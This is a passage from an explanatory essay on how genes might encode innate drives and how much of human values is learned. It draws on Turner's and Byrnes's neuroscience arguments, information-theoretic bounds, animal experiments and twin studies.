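A rule that wires up a walking circuit only has to deal with muscles and senses, which genes put in roughly the same places in every animal. A drive also has to be about something. Hunger is fairly easy to specify genetically, because the state of the blood and stomach reaches the brain as chemical and nerve signals. A drive towards status or away from death is much harder, because the brain has to learn what status and death are, and nothing in the DNA determines which neurons will represent them. Cognitive scientists call a general version of this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how an internal symbol gets connected to the thing it stands for.

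### Turner's argument

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner made the argument mentioned earlier, that genes cannot simply wire fear to a person's concept of death. He starts with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. Even if the AI will learn a good concept of a tree during training, the engineer cannot write a program beforehand that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows yet which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

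Turner thinks that genes face the same obstacle:

1. A person's learned concepts are probably in the cortex, which probably starts out with random connections.
2. So a concept such as death forms at a place, and in a code, that nobody could predict. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. Genes can attach a ready-made circuit only to signals whose location is predictable.
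4. So genes cannot build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.
5. The same applies to thoughts about family, power, cheating on a partner or someone else's higher status. People's attitudes to these things must come from simpler innate machinery combined with learning.

Genes could make a brain want particular things by using sensory signals, because the cells that carry those signals are always in the same place. For example, genes could connect the cells that carry signals out of the eye to a circuit that detects cute faces, and connect that circuit to reward.

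Turner accepts that genes influence what people come to care about, but denies that they do so through a detector for the thought itself. He first put the chance that genes can reach several interesting concepts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

The first step is a little too strong, because the ferrets in the previous section show that at least some of the cortex does not start out random. But a preference for lines at particular angles is far simpler than a concept of death, and Turner says his conclusion could hold without the first step.

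### What would it cost to find a concept?

If an adult has 100,000 concepts, picking out one of them takes only about 17 bits, as long as they are in a known order, like the words in a dictionary. The concepts in a brain have no such order, so the difficulty is mostly in finding the right one. Turner's critics have proposed several ways to do this.

One way is to search by example. The genome could store a few pictures of trees, run them through the finished brain, and attach the drive to whichever neuron responded most strongly. Ten black-and-white pictures, each 32 pixels square, would take 10,240 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes. That is eight times the 160 bytes allowed earlier for a simple drive, but still tiny compared with the genome. The critic who suggested this did not think brains store actual pictures. Looser tests would also work, and could take far fewer bits. If one concept in ten passes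 each test, five independent tests would narrow 100,000 concepts to one.

The tests for death might check for something that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that illness and sleep are learned concepts too, so each test has the original problem. A colleague added that children often have to learn from adults that death is more than a long sleep. People can also work out that dying would prevent nearly everything else they want, so they need no special drive to fear it. The critic conceded that fear of death could arise this way. Search by example looks more promising where the tests can use the senses directly, though it also needs some machinery to run the search.

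Another proposal is that concepts do form at predictable places. Touch and vision enter the cortex at fixed points, and if related concepts always form at similar distances from one another, those fixed points might determine the rest of the map. Specifying a concept's location would then take little information. One neuron among the 10^10 in the cortex takes about 33 bits to specify, and one patch among 10,000 takes about 13.

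Turner's answer is that people born blind use their visual cortex for other things, so their concept of a person should form somewhere else, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does. Later evidence makes this argument less decisive. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues had people who were blind from birth feel 3D-printed faces, and found that a patch of cortex in about the same place as in sighted people responded selectively to faces. Practised readers also use roughly the same patch as one another for written words, although writing is too recent for genes to have set one aside. So some categories do have a usual place in the cortex, to within about a centimetre. But these are categories of things that people see or touch, and it is much less clear that status has a usual place.

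Genes could also bias only what the brain attends to and let it learn what to fear. If snake-like shapes reliably draw attention, an animal frightened near a snake will learn to fear the snake rather than the grass around it. This requires only a crude shape detector. A template of 100 points, each specified as light or dark, takes 100 bits.

The last proposal relies on the fact that animals regulated hunger, temperature and mating long before they had anything like a human cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from these older control systems as inputs and learned to predict them. A concept of danger would then become tied to a racing heart without any search. The genome would need little extra information, since specifying one of 1,000 existing signals takes ten bits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this possibility, but he asked for evidence that it extends to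 abstract concepts.

### Learning and steering

Byrnes has built the last two ideas into a theory of the whole brain. His *Two Subsystems*, part of the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. He thinks its connections start out random and its first outputs are useless. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes wire most of it directly, and it supplies reflexes, rewards and other signals that guide learning. A squirrel and a person can have similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things, because different events reward them.

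Byrnes accepts Turner's point that innate circuits cannot use learned concepts directly, and infers that the steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. For example, mice run from a dark blob expanding overhead, which is often a swooping bird. Genes cannot link running to whichever cells in the visual cortex learn to recognise such blobs, but they can link it to the superior colliculus, a small visual area in the brainstem with largely innate wiring.

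The theory connects the two subsystems through what Byrnes calls a *short-term predictor*. In *Big Picture of Motivation*, he describes this as a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. It takes inputs from many parts of the cortex, and the signal itself, when it arrives, corrects the prediction. Marblestone explained the idea to Patel with the case of a spider, which works roughly like this:

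1. Something small, dark and fast moves towards a person's body. The superior colliculus detects it, and the person flinches.
2. The same detection pulls the person's eyes and attention towards the thing, so the neurons that represent spiders become active in the cortex.
3. A predictor for flinching, perhaps in the amygdala, had not predicted this flinch. Its connections from the neurons that were active at the time become stronger.
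4. After several such events, activity in the spider neurons is enough to set off the predictor. If a friend says that there is a spider on the person's back, the word activates those neurons, and the person tenses up without seeing anything.

Genes can make a brain react to spiders without encoding the concept of a spider. They specify a crude detector, a flinch and a predictor of flinches, and the brain learns the concept as it learns to predict when it will flinch.

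A simple learning rule shows how this could work. Let x_i be 1 if input *i* is active and 0 if it is not, and let w_i be the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction is

p = Σ w_i x_i.

After each event, every strength changes by

Δw_i = η(y − p)x_i,

where y is 1 if the person flinched and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of learning.

This rule helps answer an objection from a reader of Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The reader asked why a person doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes when a spider lands on one in a dark basement. Byrnes first replied that the person would focus mostly on the spider. He then accepted that the person does learn something about the bike, but said the effect is usually too weak to notice.

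Suppose η is 0.2 and all the strengths start at zero. After the first scare, the connections from the spider, the bike and the basement each have a strength of 0.2. If the person then sees exercise bikes in ten different places and nothing happens, the bike's strength falls to about 0.02. If four more spiders appear, each in unfamiliar surroundings, the spider's strength rises to 0.67. The predictor ends up responding mainly to spiders because only spiders were present at every scare.

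### From spiders to shame

As an example of a social drive, Marblestone describes his own worry that the AI researcher Yann LeCun might hear him explain one of LeCun's theories badly on a podcast. Human genes contain nothing about LeCun or podcasts, yet the thought could trigger innate shame. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem responds to crude cues of friendliness and rank, and predictors learn which concepts go with those cues. Later, the concepts alone can trigger the reaction.

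This still leaves the question of what the crude cues could be. Social standing depends on how other people feel, and Byrnes suggests that the brain works this out by reusing its concepts of its own feelings:

1. A child feels pleasure and notices that she smiles at such times, so her concepts of pleasure and smiling become linked.
2. A predictor learns which concept goes with the steering subsystem's own pleasure signal. It learns only while the child is paying attention to her own body.
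3. The child sees her friend Zoe. An innate detector for other people responds, and the child's attention briefly moves away from her own body.
4. Zoe's smile weakly activates the child's concept of pleasure, which sets off the predictor.
5. A gate that opens only while the person detector is active passes this response to the steering subsystem, where it serves as a sign that somebody else is happy.

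The restriction in step 2 matters because a person reading a novel may be thinking about a character's rage while feeling calm. If the predictor for anger kept learning at such times, it would gradually lose the link between the concept of rage and actual rage.

Byrnes claims that a circuit using this signal could produce compassion towards people one likes and spite towards people one hates. He thinks the same circuit also makes it rewarding to feel liked or admired, and that much status-seeking comes from this. If he is right, people can desire status without an innate detector for it, which would answer Sutskever's puzzle about social desires. But Byrnes is far more confident about innate detectors and predictors than about this circuit. He calls his examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

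A commenter on *Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts*, another post in the series, raised the problem that a parent's predictor for "my child" has to keep learning as the child grows up. The parent's own concepts also change, so the predictor's inputs may come to mean something else. Byrnes answered a similar worry by noting that adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that the neurons representing a concept stay much the same after early childhood.

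In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Marblestone supports the theory and reports that Byrnes expects hundreds to thousands of predictors. His most useful evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to how close each note comes to the memorised song. These responses weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. An innate reward can therefore depend on something the animal has learned, which is the part of the theory that most needed support.

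Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. This looks like a small set of separate predictors. Marblestone also cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which used a simple detector for one object setting another in motion to learn to recognise hands, and then to work out where people were looking. So a crude cue can teach a system a fairly sophisticated concept, at least in a simulation. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated.

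The predictors would take up very little of the genome. Matching each of 1,000 predictors with one of 1,000 steering signals would take about 10,000 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes. The predictors could all share one general design. Nearly all the specific information would be in the steering subsystem's detectors and reactions.

### How long is the innate code?

In a review of *The Heart of the Brain*, by the neuroscientist Gareth Leng, Byrnes guesses that reasonably complete pseudocode for the human hypothalamus might run to a few thousand lines, and "certainly not millions". In his sample pseudocode, when an animal is about to starve, the code lowers its sex drive, raises its pain tolerance, makes it feel hungry and makes eating more rewarding.

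If a few thousand lines means 3,000, with 40 one-byte characters each, the code takes 120 kilobytes. Program code is repetitive, so it might compress to a quarter of that, which is 30 kilobytes, or ten bytes a line. At that rate, 2,000 to 5,000 lines would take 20 to 50 kilobytes, near the bottom of the earlier range for drives of 16 kilobytes to 25 megabytes. A 160-byte drive would have 16 lines, about twice as many as Byrnes's starvation sample. His separate guess of hundreds of lines for compassion and similar drives comes to a few kilobytes.

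The guess could be too low as a measure of all innate drives, because it leaves out the brainstem and because one line of pseudocode can stand for a lot of biology. An instruction to produce a feeling of hunger, for example, is short only if something else already specifies what hunger is and how to produce it. The guess could also be too high, because much of the hypothalamus regulates body temperature, growth, milk production and the like.

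Byrnes also supports his figure by pointing out that the genome has only about 25,000 genes to build the entire brain and body. His guess rests partly on the genome argument, and so it isn't independent evidence for that argument.

A map of connections provides a rough check. The review describes a 2019 study led by Larry Swanson that divided the hypothalamus into 65 regions on each side of the brain and reported 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. Recording whether each possible connection exists takes 16,770 bits, or 2.1 kilobytes. The real code is probably much longer, because a list of connections between regions leaves out much of the detail. One region, the arcuate nucleus, contains at least a dozen groups of neurons with different jobs, and many of them communicate by releasing small proteins that spread well beyond their immediate neighbours.

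### Newborns, chicks and snakes

The theory needs innate detectors that are crude but good enough to get learning started. The best-known candidate in humans detects faces. In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved simple drawings in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled. Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues confirmed in 1991 that newborns follow face-like patterns further, and found that this tendency fades in the second month. Morton and Johnson proposed that an innate mechanism points the baby towards faces, and that a second system in the cortex then learns about them. Byrnes's account of social learning starts in much the same way.

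Researchers disagree about how specific the mechanism is. Francesca Simion's group in Padua found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns look nothing like a face. A preference for top-heavy patterns would take even fewer bits to specify than a face detector, and might work nearly as well for a baby who mostly sees people.

Experiments on whether monkeys have an innate interest in faces have produced conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face, and they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, but theirs looked more at hands and did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. Both studies used few animals. The second suggests that any innate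 interest monkeys have in faces may not last without early experience of seeing them.

The location of the detector is also uncertain. In adult monkeys, the superior colliculus seems to depend on the visual cortex to detect faces. In 2024, Gongchen Yu and colleagues found that cells in the colliculus responded more strongly to faces within 40 milliseconds, which seems to fit Byrnes's theory very well. But the responses almost disappeared when the researchers blocked the main route from the eye to the visual cortex. A newborn's colliculus could work differently, and Byrnes is not certain that the innate detectors are there.

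Newly hatched chicks provide clearer evidence. They *imprint*, meaning they learn to follow a conspicuous moving object they see early in life, normally their mother. Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe trained some chicks to follow a red box and others to follow a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken. Damage to one part of the forebrain largely removed the preference for the box, but chicks trained on the fowl mostly kept their preference after the same damage. This suggests that chicks have an innate attraction to hen-like objects and a separate system that learns about particular objects.

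The innate part of a chick's preference is not very selective. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred points that moved like the joints of a walking hen to points that moved in other ways, but points that moved like the joints of a walking cat attracted them just as much. Detecting animal-like movement is good enough because the first animal a chick sees is usually its mother.

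Turner doesn't think imprinting answers his argument, because the chick's detector uses only sensory signals, which he never thought were out of reach. That is correct, but Byrnes's theory doesn't need the detector to use anything else. Turner made his last reduction, to 3%, after reading an older criticism of the word "innate". The psychologist Daniel Lehrman had pointed out that a chick's pecking develops from movements it makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to study how a behaviour develops, but genes could still be why nearly every chick develops pecking.

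Experiments on monkeys suggest that an innate bias can affect what an animal learns to fear without producing the fear by itself. Monkeys raised in a laboratory generally show little fear of snakes. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of one object and calm near another. Those that saw the other monkey react fearfully to a toy snake or toy crocodile became afraid of these objects, but those that saw the same reaction to flowers or a toy rabbit did not.

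Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues (2017) found that six-month-old babies' pupils widened more for pictures of spiders than for flowers, and more for snakes than for fish. Wider pupils show that a baby is more alert, but not necessarily that it is afraid. So in Byrnes's spider example, the innate part could be closer to alertness than to fear, and the fear could come from other people's reactions or from being startled. The predictor would still work in the same way.

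### Where the different cell types are

If genes specify many separate reactions in the steering subsystem and only a general learning method elsewhere, the steering subsystem should have more varied cells. Marblestone explained to Patel that the wiring rules described earlier can single out a group of neurons only if its cells differ from other neurons.

Several atlases of the mouse brain, published in 2023, allow a test. Researchers measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouped similar cells into types. The two largest atlases each list about 5,000 types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but most types of neuron are in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Areas of the cortex share largely the same types, with modest variations, while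 most small regions of the deep structures have types of their own.

Chen and Macosko conclude that the learning subsystem grows by adding copies of the same units, while the steering subsystem grows by adding new types. The human cortex could therefore expand rapidly with little new genetic information. Marblestone compares this to a neural network program, where building eight layers takes hardly more code than building three.

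The same pattern seems to hold in people. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) made an atlas of more than three million cells from three donors and found an especially great variety of cells in the brainstem.

There is some evidence that these cells affect what animals want. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair or shame. But an electrode also affects nearby fibres that lead elsewhere, so the human cases do not prove that the code for shame is where the electrode was placed.

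The atlases match the prediction, but they don't show that most of the variety in cell types produces drives. Swallowing alone requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, and much of the steering subsystem does similar jobs. The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Chen and Macosko took the idea of two subsystems from Byrnes, whom they thank for help with the writing. Their agreement with him is therefore not independent support, although the atlases were finished before they made their proposal.

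The number of cell types also gives a rough estimate of the information needed to specify the wiring. Suppose the steering subsystem has 3,000 types of neuron, and each type connects to 20 others. Naming one type out of 3,000 takes about 11.6 bits, so the whole list would take roughly 690,000 bits, or 87 kilobytes. This total covers breathing and swallowing as well as drives, but leaves out the strength of each connection and the instructions for making each type of cell.

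Marblestone suggested to Patel that biologists could improve the estimate by finding the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's cell types and adding up how much of the genome they occupy. This would replace part of the guesswork with a measurement, though the total would still include genes that other organs also use.

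## Does a small genome imply that human values are mostly learned?

Even an exact count of the bits behind innate drives would not settle how much of what people value is learned. The last step of the genome argument concludes that values are mostly learned because the innate part is small. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) reasons similarly about the whole brain. It argues that an untrained brain must be describable in megabytes, partly because a genome of about 700 megabytes has to encode it, while the trained brain of a 20-year-old would need terabytes, so the difference must come from learning. But those terabytes also include faces, routes and telephone numbers, and values are only a part of them.

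### Simple generators, complicated values

In the discussion of his talk *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, Wentworth agrees with Yudkowsky that human values have no short description. He thinks the generators of those values may still have one, because the rest of the values' content comes from the environment.

Suppose children were born with a rule to enjoy whatever music was playing during their happiest hours. The rule might fit in a few lines of code. A child in Lagos and a child in Vienna would come to love different songs, and a full description of either child's taste would have to include those songs. That description could take megabytes, nearly all of which would have come from music the child heard on the radio.

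A commenter objected that many values are cultural. Wentworth found this plausible but thought it mostly didn't affect his argument, because culture is part of a child's environment. Someone who knew the generators would still need data from a particular culture to work out what its members typically value.

### The argument as an inequality

Let V be a full description of one person's values and G the person's genome. Let D be the fixed rules of development, such as physics, chemistry and the workings of the egg. Let E be everything that happens to the person, including chance events in the embryo. If G, D and E together determine V, then

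K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(D) + K(E) + c,

where K is description length and c is a small constant. The reason is that a program containing G, D and E could run the person's development and print the result. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a more general result by Leonid Levin, that no deterministic procedure can increase the information one string holds about another by more than a constant.

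The three terms overlap, so the sum is usually too high. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the rule for removing the overlap. Describing two objects together takes about as many bits as describing one of them, plus the bits needed to describe the other to somebody who already has the first. Apart from small corrections, this gives

K(V) ≤ K(G) + K(D | G) + K(E | G, D) + c,

where the bar means "given". The last term counts only the experience that nobody could work out from the genome and the rules of development.

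If that term is large, the genome puts no useful limit on values. The genome and the rules of development limit values by themselves only if experience makes no difference to V or the relevant experience can be derived. A lot of human experience is predictable in this way, since nearly every baby gets hungry, falls over and depends on somebody larger. If people everywhere learn to value something from such experiences, the learning adds few bits to the description. So even a value that everyone has to learn can have a description no longer than the genome's.

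The inequality also gives only a ceiling, while step 5 of the argument needs a floor. If a person's values had a 10-kilobyte description, a 16-kilobyte set of drives would have room for all of them, and the small genome would tell us nothing about learning. The inference works only if values take more bits than the innate part can supply. Rearranging the inequality shows how much must then come from experience:

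K(E | G, D) ≥ K(V) − K(G) − K(D | G) − c.

The genome argument depends on the premise that human values are complex. It also requires an estimate of how many bytes it takes to specify those values, which Yudkowsky's case for complexity does not give.

### How many bytes do human values take?

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, the essay that proposed simulating people from their DNA, estimates that the simulation would start from about 10 gigabytes of data, made up of the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed a society, some biochemistry, and facts such as the Earth's climate. To show that the simulation is possible in principle, the author imagines a quantum computer that can simulate every atom in a human body, though a cruder simulation would probably do.

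The crops and the climate only keep the simulated people alive, so the limit on values is still about the size of the human genome. The author thinks this limit may still be ten or a hundred times too high because so much DNA does nothing.

This limit leaves out history and social context. Simulated people would speak languages and follow religions, but these would not include Portuguese or Islam. Describing what an actual Portuguese speaker or Muslim cares about would require extra data to specify which history happened. In terms of the inequality, the simulation can derive the kinds of experience people have, but not any actual person's experience.

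The amount of computing is also absurd, so the essay turns to the more practical question of how much usable information about people a machine only slightly cleverer than us would need before anyone could reasonably trust it to look after them.

The low estimate is based on what zookeepers and parents know. Someone who had learned the contents of about ten books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, each a thousand pages long, could probably keep a given species alive. Those books would take up about 100 megabytes. A handful of good books on parenting, or 10 megabytes, makes a noticeable difference to how people raise children, so the author guesses that everything a parent has learned about parenting comes to about 100 megabytes. The high estimate is based on a library with a hundred long books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology. With plenty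 of pictures, the library might take up a terabyte. The range is therefore 10^8 to 10^12 bytes.

These figures are really the sizes of manuals for looking after people. Much of a veterinary textbook is about anatomy, and a zoo can keep an animal alive without giving it what it wants. The author says that the range is not meant to cover a complete model of human values, which might be "truly vast" in any usable form. The author also assumes that the machine already has a language model trained on the internet, which would contain a great deal about people. The top of the range is about 1,300 times the storage bound of the genome, but the two are compatible because a description that someone can use quickly may be much longer than the shortest one.

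### How much does experience add?

The senses take in far more than anyone remembers. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate total sensory input at about 10^9 bits per second and behavioural output at about 10 bits per second. At that input rate, twenty years of 16-hour days would bring in about 50 petabytes. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the 10-bit figure fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement.

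Most of this input has no lasting effect on a person. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people learn about two bits per second. After forgetting, this leaves roughly two billion bits over a lifetime, or about 240 megabytes, according to *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011).

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a similar estimate for language alone. They measured learning by how much it reduces uncertainty. Their best guess is that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, assuming an adult knows 40,000 words and each meaning takes 300 bits.

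| Quantity | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Innate drives, from Byrnes's guess about pseudocode | 20–50 kilobytes |
| Innate drives, widest range | 16 kilobytes – 25 megabytes |
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.5 megabytes |
| Everything a person remembers, by Landauer's estimate | 240 megabytes |
| Sensory input over 20 years | 50 petabytes |

Landauer's total is about ten times the highest figure for drives and thousands of times the lowest, but only some of what people remember relates to what they care about. If that share were 1%, it would come to 2.4 megabytes. This would be roughly 50 to 120 times the size of the innate code if Byrnes's estimate is right, but only a tenth of it if drives take up 25 megabytes. Byrnes's figure seems more plausible than the top of the range, so most of the information in people's values probably comes from learning, though the size of the genome alone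 doesn't establish this.

### Information and influence

A small amount of information can have a large effect. Imagine a learner with a one-kilobyte reward program and a gigabyte of experience. It has spent its childhood being carried around a town, and it knows where people gather at every hour and how to get there. Its program gives it a reward of

r = s × (people nearby) − (kilometres walked),

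where s is +1. At noon the market, a kilometre away, has 40 people in it, and the quarry, three kilometres away, has none. The market is worth 40 − 1 = 39 and the quarry is worth −3, so the learner goes to the market.

If s is −1 instead, the market is worth −41 and the quarry is still worth −3, so the learner goes to the quarry. It has the same knowledge of the town, but uses it to avoid people. The program makes up about a millionth of the learner's information, and the sign of s is one bit in eight billion.

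Experience can also reverse what the learner pursues. Suppose the program includes a penalty of 100 for pain, and crowds in another town throw stones at the learner. With s at +1, the market there is worth 39 − 100 = −61, so the learner prefers the quarry. The amount of information in something is a poor guide to how much difference it makes. Most of the bits in a person's values could come from learning even if genes largely determined what the person pursues.

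Byrnes similarly thinks, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, that a brain-like learning system given each of a thousand different reward functions in turn could end up with a thousand "wildly different" sets of desires, though they might all lead to similar behaviour for a while. Specifying one of those functions takes only ten bits.

In language, a small amount of information can have a large influence. Mollica and Piantadosi attribute only about 700 of the 12.5 million bits in their estimate to syntax, the rules for arranging words, but these rules determine whether a sentence means that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog.

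They also consider an extreme case in which a child is born with all 40,000 concepts that the words express. The child would still have to learn which word goes with which concept, which would take about 554,000 bits, or 69 kilobytes. Similarly, a person born with a desire for status would still have to learn who has status and what counts as a sign of it.

Genes that have nothing to do with drives can also influence values. In his talk, Wentworth set aside many genes as mere biology, which a commenter called a mistake. Disorders of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, change people's moods and so the values they express. The commenter also expected to have different values after a two-day adolescence, or with skin that felt no pain. Step 3 of the genome argument counts only the information that concerns reward. That is a reasonable way to measure the length of the description of drives, but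 it leaves out some of the genes' influence on values.

### A few general drives or many specific ones?

A small genome could encode many specific drives, not just a few very general ones. If each drive takes 160 bytes, 100 kilobytes would hold about 600, and Byrnes's 20 to 50 kilobytes would hold between 125 and 300.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues for a short list on other grounds. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he proposes that most human drives derive from *empowerment*, which roughly means having many options. The idea comes from work by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) define empowerment as the capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. In symbols, it is

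max I(A; S),

where A is a series of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A prisoner who can reach four places has two bits of empowerment, and a free person who can reach 1,024 places has ten.

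Cannell notes that people reproduce decades after birth, which is much too far ahead for a young brain to plan. But almost any distant goal is easier to reach with health, knowledge, money and allies. Evolution could therefore have rewarded brains for gaining options (empowerment), which would lead to ambition, curiosity and even fun. He treats sexual attraction as the main exception, along with love and altruism. He also cites simulations in which agents that seek only empowerment, or something close to it, learn to use keys, escape predators and walk.

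Yudkowsky had argued for a long list in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He asks why evolution didn't give people the single goal of spreading their genes, since someone with that goal would eat, explore and raise children to achieve it. Part of his answer is that such a person would need to know what leads to reproduction, and biologists have only recently begun to fully understand this.

He also argues from the order in which things evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal could not foresee that eating fat in autumn would help it survive the winter and breed in spring, so animals evolved to like the taste of fat. By the time brains that could plan appeared, selection for reproduction had already produced "a thousand shards of desire". It was much simpler for those brains to plan how to get the existing rewards than for evolution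 to replace the whole system.

A similar objection applies to empowerment. The formula is short, but using it requires a model of the consequences of one's actions, which newborns hardly have. Byrnes therefore doubts that babies can work out what will empower them. He thinks people have many separate drives that tend to preserve their options, such as a fear of heights. A quick temper may also help someone by teaching others not to cross them, but hot-tempered people don't usually get angry for that reason.

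Cannell replied that babies first learn to control their own limbs, and that the same general reward for control then leads them to try to influence their parents, whose moods matter a great deal to them. He thinks the desire for status grows out of this. If he is right, evolution did not have to encode anything about status, which would solve Sutskever's puzzle differently from Byrnes's proposal.

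People sometimes give up options on purpose. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed to protesters who let others tie them to a tree and tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean. Cannell answered that most such choices exchange one kind of empowerment for another, as when the tourist spends money but gains a story to tell friends. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is an exception. His answer may be right about the tourist, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nearly every choice opens up some option.

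Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about why people like pictures of trees and water. Byrnes suspects that a crude visual detector in the brainstem makes certain scenes pleasant, because animals that had to find a good habitat by trial and error would often die before finding one. Cannell thinks people simply like views that offer information. Byrnes admits that neither theory makes precise predictions about what people will hang on their walls.

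This dispute shows that genome size settles little. When Byrnes suggested that a full description of a person's reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell said that this sounded reasonable. Yet Byrnes expects something like 30 separate innate social reactions and has the impression that Cannell expects about five. Evolutionary history gives a better reason to prefer the longer list, since animals needed working rewards long before they could estimate their options.

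### Why draw the line at genes?

Another commenter on Wentworth's talk asked why anyone should "carve such a clear and small circle around genes" and call only those the generators. Stone Age people had much the same genes as people today but different values. Schools, religions and languages also turn a child's experience into values, so one could count them as generators.

No single number is the genes' share of the information in a person's values, because innate drives and culture overlap. Suppose that a set of drives takes 100 kilobytes to describe, a culture takes 10,000, and the two together take 10,060. They share 40 kilobytes, because we can infer a good deal about what people find rewarding from their culture's recipes and love songs. The drives account for 100 kilobytes of the total if we describe them first but only 60 if we describe the culture first, and both ways of dividing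 the total are correct.

Wentworth's line is still useful. The question he was asked defined the generators as the part that cannot be learned from the environment, which corresponds to the 60 kilobytes. Someone with a complete record of human culture would still need to find out that part. The line is less useful for explaining why two societies' values differ, because the generators may be nearly the same in both.

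Changes in values over time support this. In about two centuries, or eight generations, slavery went from being legal in much of the world to being condemned almost everywhere. A genetic variant that starts in half the population and gives its carriers a 1% advantage would reach only about 52% in that time. So nearly all of the change must have come from experience, including what people taught one another. This is still consistent with simple generators, since Wentworth's account predicts that people with the same generators will value different things when they grow up in different worlds.

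## What do twins, cultures and selective breeding show about innate drives?

Attitudes to slavery changed too fast for genes to have been the cause, but genes may still affect what an individual values. Within a society, people who are more genetically similar also tend to have more similar politics, religion and tastes. Most of the evidence comes from twins.

### Comparing twins

Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some attitude, genes are the likely reason. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variation, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. The simplest estimates use the correlation *r* between twins, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers:

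heritability = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

shared environment = 2r_fraternal − r_identical

The rest of the variation comes from experiences that only one twin had, and from errors of measurement.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier German study that corrected for such errors. For authoritarianism, roughly a preference for obedience and convention, the correlations were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. The formulas give a heritability of 56% and a shared-environment contribution of 32%. For social dominance, a preference for some groups ranking above others, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which give a heritability of only 8% and a shared-environment contribution of 58%.

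These formulas give wrong estimates if people choose partners like themselves. In that study, the authoritarianism of the twins' mothers and fathers had a correlation of 0.45. Couples with similar attitudes probably also share some of the relevant genes, which makes their fraternal twins more alike genetically than the formulas assume. The formulas then overestimate the effect of family and underestimate the effect of genes.

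*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all published twin studies of personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, power or helping others. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The environment family members share generally had less effect, and experiences they don't share affected every value.

Individual studies are often small. *Phenotypic genetic and environmental properties of the portrait values questionnaire* used 690 Australian twins and found heritabilities of 11% to 38% for nine of ten values, but no genetic effect on the tenth, achievement. Genes seem to affect values early in life, since Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam found genetic effects on three broad groups of values in 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in *Values in Middle Childhood*.

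Twin studies of politics have larger samples. Researchers pooled data from more than 12,000 twin pairs in five democracies and found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except a question that used the words "Left–Right".

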